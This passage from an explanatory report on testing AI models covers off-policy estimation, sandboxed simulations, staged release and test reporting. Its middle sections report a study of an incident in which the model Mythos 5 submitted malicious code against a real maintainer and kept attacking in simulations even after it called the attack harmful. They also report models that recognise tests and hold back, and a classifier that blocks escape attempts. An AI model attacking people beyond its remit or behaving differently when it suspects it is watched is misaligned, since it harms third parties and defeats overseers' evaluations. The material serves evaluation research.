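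| Driving, errors × 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| Driving, errors × 100 | 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

In the maze, five well-chosen trials removed most of the error that 100 recorded runs had left. With more trials, CAD's advantage over running the target policy mostly disappeared in the maze and in driving. In one of the seven driving settings, running the target policy did slightly better. Trials with random actions helped much less, and in the moon landing they sometimes made the estimate worse. The main comparisons don't include the simplest alternative, averaging the outcomes of the target policy's trials and ignoring the logs.

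The driving recordings are real, but the new trials and the runs that supplied the true value took place in a simulator. The results therefore show how accurately CAD predicts performance in the simulator, but not how the system would drive on a road.

None of the experiments involved a language model. To apply the method to one, a tester would have to group similar conversations, much as CAD sorted states into 160 groups for the landing task and 40 for driving. If a group mixes easy and hard cases, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many trials the tester adds.

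The measure is also designed for averages. Suppose a dangerous situation makes up one step in a million in the data, but one in 100,000 of the new model's steps. This adds only 0.0001 to $\Psi$, so CAD would run almost no trials there, even if a failure could be catastrophic. Li and colleagues leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work.

### Simulated people and tools

A sandbox is an environment where a model can run commands without reaching outside systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes software for building sandboxes. The new model chooses its own actions in a sandbox, so its actions are on-policy, but the files, websites and people it interacts with may be copies or made up.

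AISI used this approach to study its July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool responses. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

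After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A test that only asked direct questions would have made the model look safe when it was about to do harm.

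Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked after the same kind of evidence had led them to say that real people would suffer. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

A simulated test can fail in the opposite direction if the model recognises it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, which generally led it to hold back.

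Bad behaviour in a simulation is harder to dismiss, even if the model may have attacked only because it knew that nobody was real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated, when they were real people. One reason it gave was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation.

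These experiments started from a real incident, so they don't show that a sandbox would have revealed the problem beforehand. The team also built 100 simulated scenarios from scratch, and other models attacked in a range of them. This suggests that a simulated test can uncover such behaviour if its designers think to include an opportunity for it.

Simulated users need a separate check against real ones, because two simulators can agree, as they largely did in *TurnFlow*, and still differ from people.

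Testers can use old conversations to check the simulator, because a customer reacts to the messages on the screen, whichever model wrote them. A tester can give the simulator the start of a recorded conversation, have it write the customer's next message, and compare that message with what the real customer wrote.

In the shop's 10,000 old conversations, the old model made 50 mistakes by acting at once. Suppose 30 of those customers noticed and complained, but the simulated customer complains every time. The new model would make about 400 such mistakes in 10,000 conversations. Real customers would notice 240 of them and complain, and overlook the other 160, whereas the simulation would produce 400 complaints. If the new model argues with half of the customers who complain, the simulation would show 200 arguments instead of 120. It would also include none of the 160 conversations in which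 the customer overlooks the mistake.

The tester could adjust the simulated customer to complain 60% of the time, although that figure comes from 50 cases and has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The old records can't show how people would respond to something the old model never did. If the new model starts offering discounts, the simulated customer's reaction is a guess until real customers have been offered some.

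### Gradual release

In a staged release, a developer gives the new model to a small share of users, monitors the results, and expands access only if the results are acceptable. The early conversations are on-policy and involve real users, so they can reveal problems that no simulation included. Giving staff limited access to OpenAI's long-running internal model revealed such problems.

Suppose the shop first tries the new model on 200 conversations and withdraws it if it makes seven or more errors. We would expect the new model to make 8.4 errors and the old one 2.8. The shop would withdraw the new model about three times in four, but it would withdraw a model as good as the old one only about 2% of the time. On average, the trial would lead to between five and six more errors than using the old model, and staff could probably correct most of them.

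This works much less well for rare failures. The table shows the chance of detecting at least one failure if the model fails once in 10,000 conversations:

| Conversations in the stage | If monitoring catches every failure | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |

If monitoring catches half of the failures, an average of two will have happened by the time the developer sees the first. That might be tolerable for rude replies, but not for a failure that could cause irreversible harm. A small release therefore can't replace earlier testing for the most dangerous behaviour.

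Monitoring must also be quick enough to limit the damage. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert after the agent had acted, and the institute has since added monitoring that can block actions during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

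However, blocking changes the data, because once the classifier ends a task, the developer can't learn what the model would have done next. The measured rate of harm is for the model and classifier together, so it applies to the released product only if the product has the same protection.

Early users who are employees or volunteers may make different requests than ordinary customers and notice more mistakes. A developer who picks users at random for each stage avoids most of this problem, as long as the model's tasks don't change when access expands.

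### What a test report should say about its data

All these methods produce mixed evidence. The opening message may come from a real customer, the next replies from an old model and the rest from the new model and a simulated user. A single pass rate doesn't show the mixture, so a report should give the origin of each part. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Part of the test | Who or what produced it, and when | Match with the release |
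|---|---|---|
| Opening messages | Old model's customers, January to March | Same shop, but requests may have changed since |
| Earlier replies | Old model, January to March | Acted at once in 10% of conversations; new model does so in 80% |
| Reply under test | New model, April | Same version, instructions and filters as the release |
| Later customer messages | Simulated customer, April | Complaints compared with 50 real cases |
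| Grades | Another language model, April | Staff checked 200 of them |

The dates matter because users, prices and websites change even if the model stays the same. The report should also name the new model's version and settings, including any filters that the testers switched off. AISI's account of its incident, for example, states that the agents had internet access and no filters against hacking.

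Testers should also say how they chose the items, especially if they kept prompts that an older model had failed.

Testers should measure overlap numerically where possible. For a single decision, they can run the new model on the old prompts and count how often it acts as the old one did. The effective sample size, which equals $n/\Psi$ here, makes the result easier to interpret. In the shop, adding the 1,111 targeted trials to the old conversations raises the effective sample size from about 1,550 to about 3,250.

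In longer tasks, the old data may cover the new model's first decision but not the situations it reaches later. To check those, the tester would have to let the new model continue, in a sandbox or a small release, and count how many of the situations it reaches have close matches in the old data. The tester should also report how they decided that two situations were alike, because a loose rule can make almost any dataset appear to cover the new model.

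Finally, the report should list what the test did not cover. For the shop, this might include customers writing in other languages, orders too large to refund and conversations longer than ten turns. The report should also list any results the testers left out, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Astra. Otherwise, a reader could assume that a missing result means the test found no problems.
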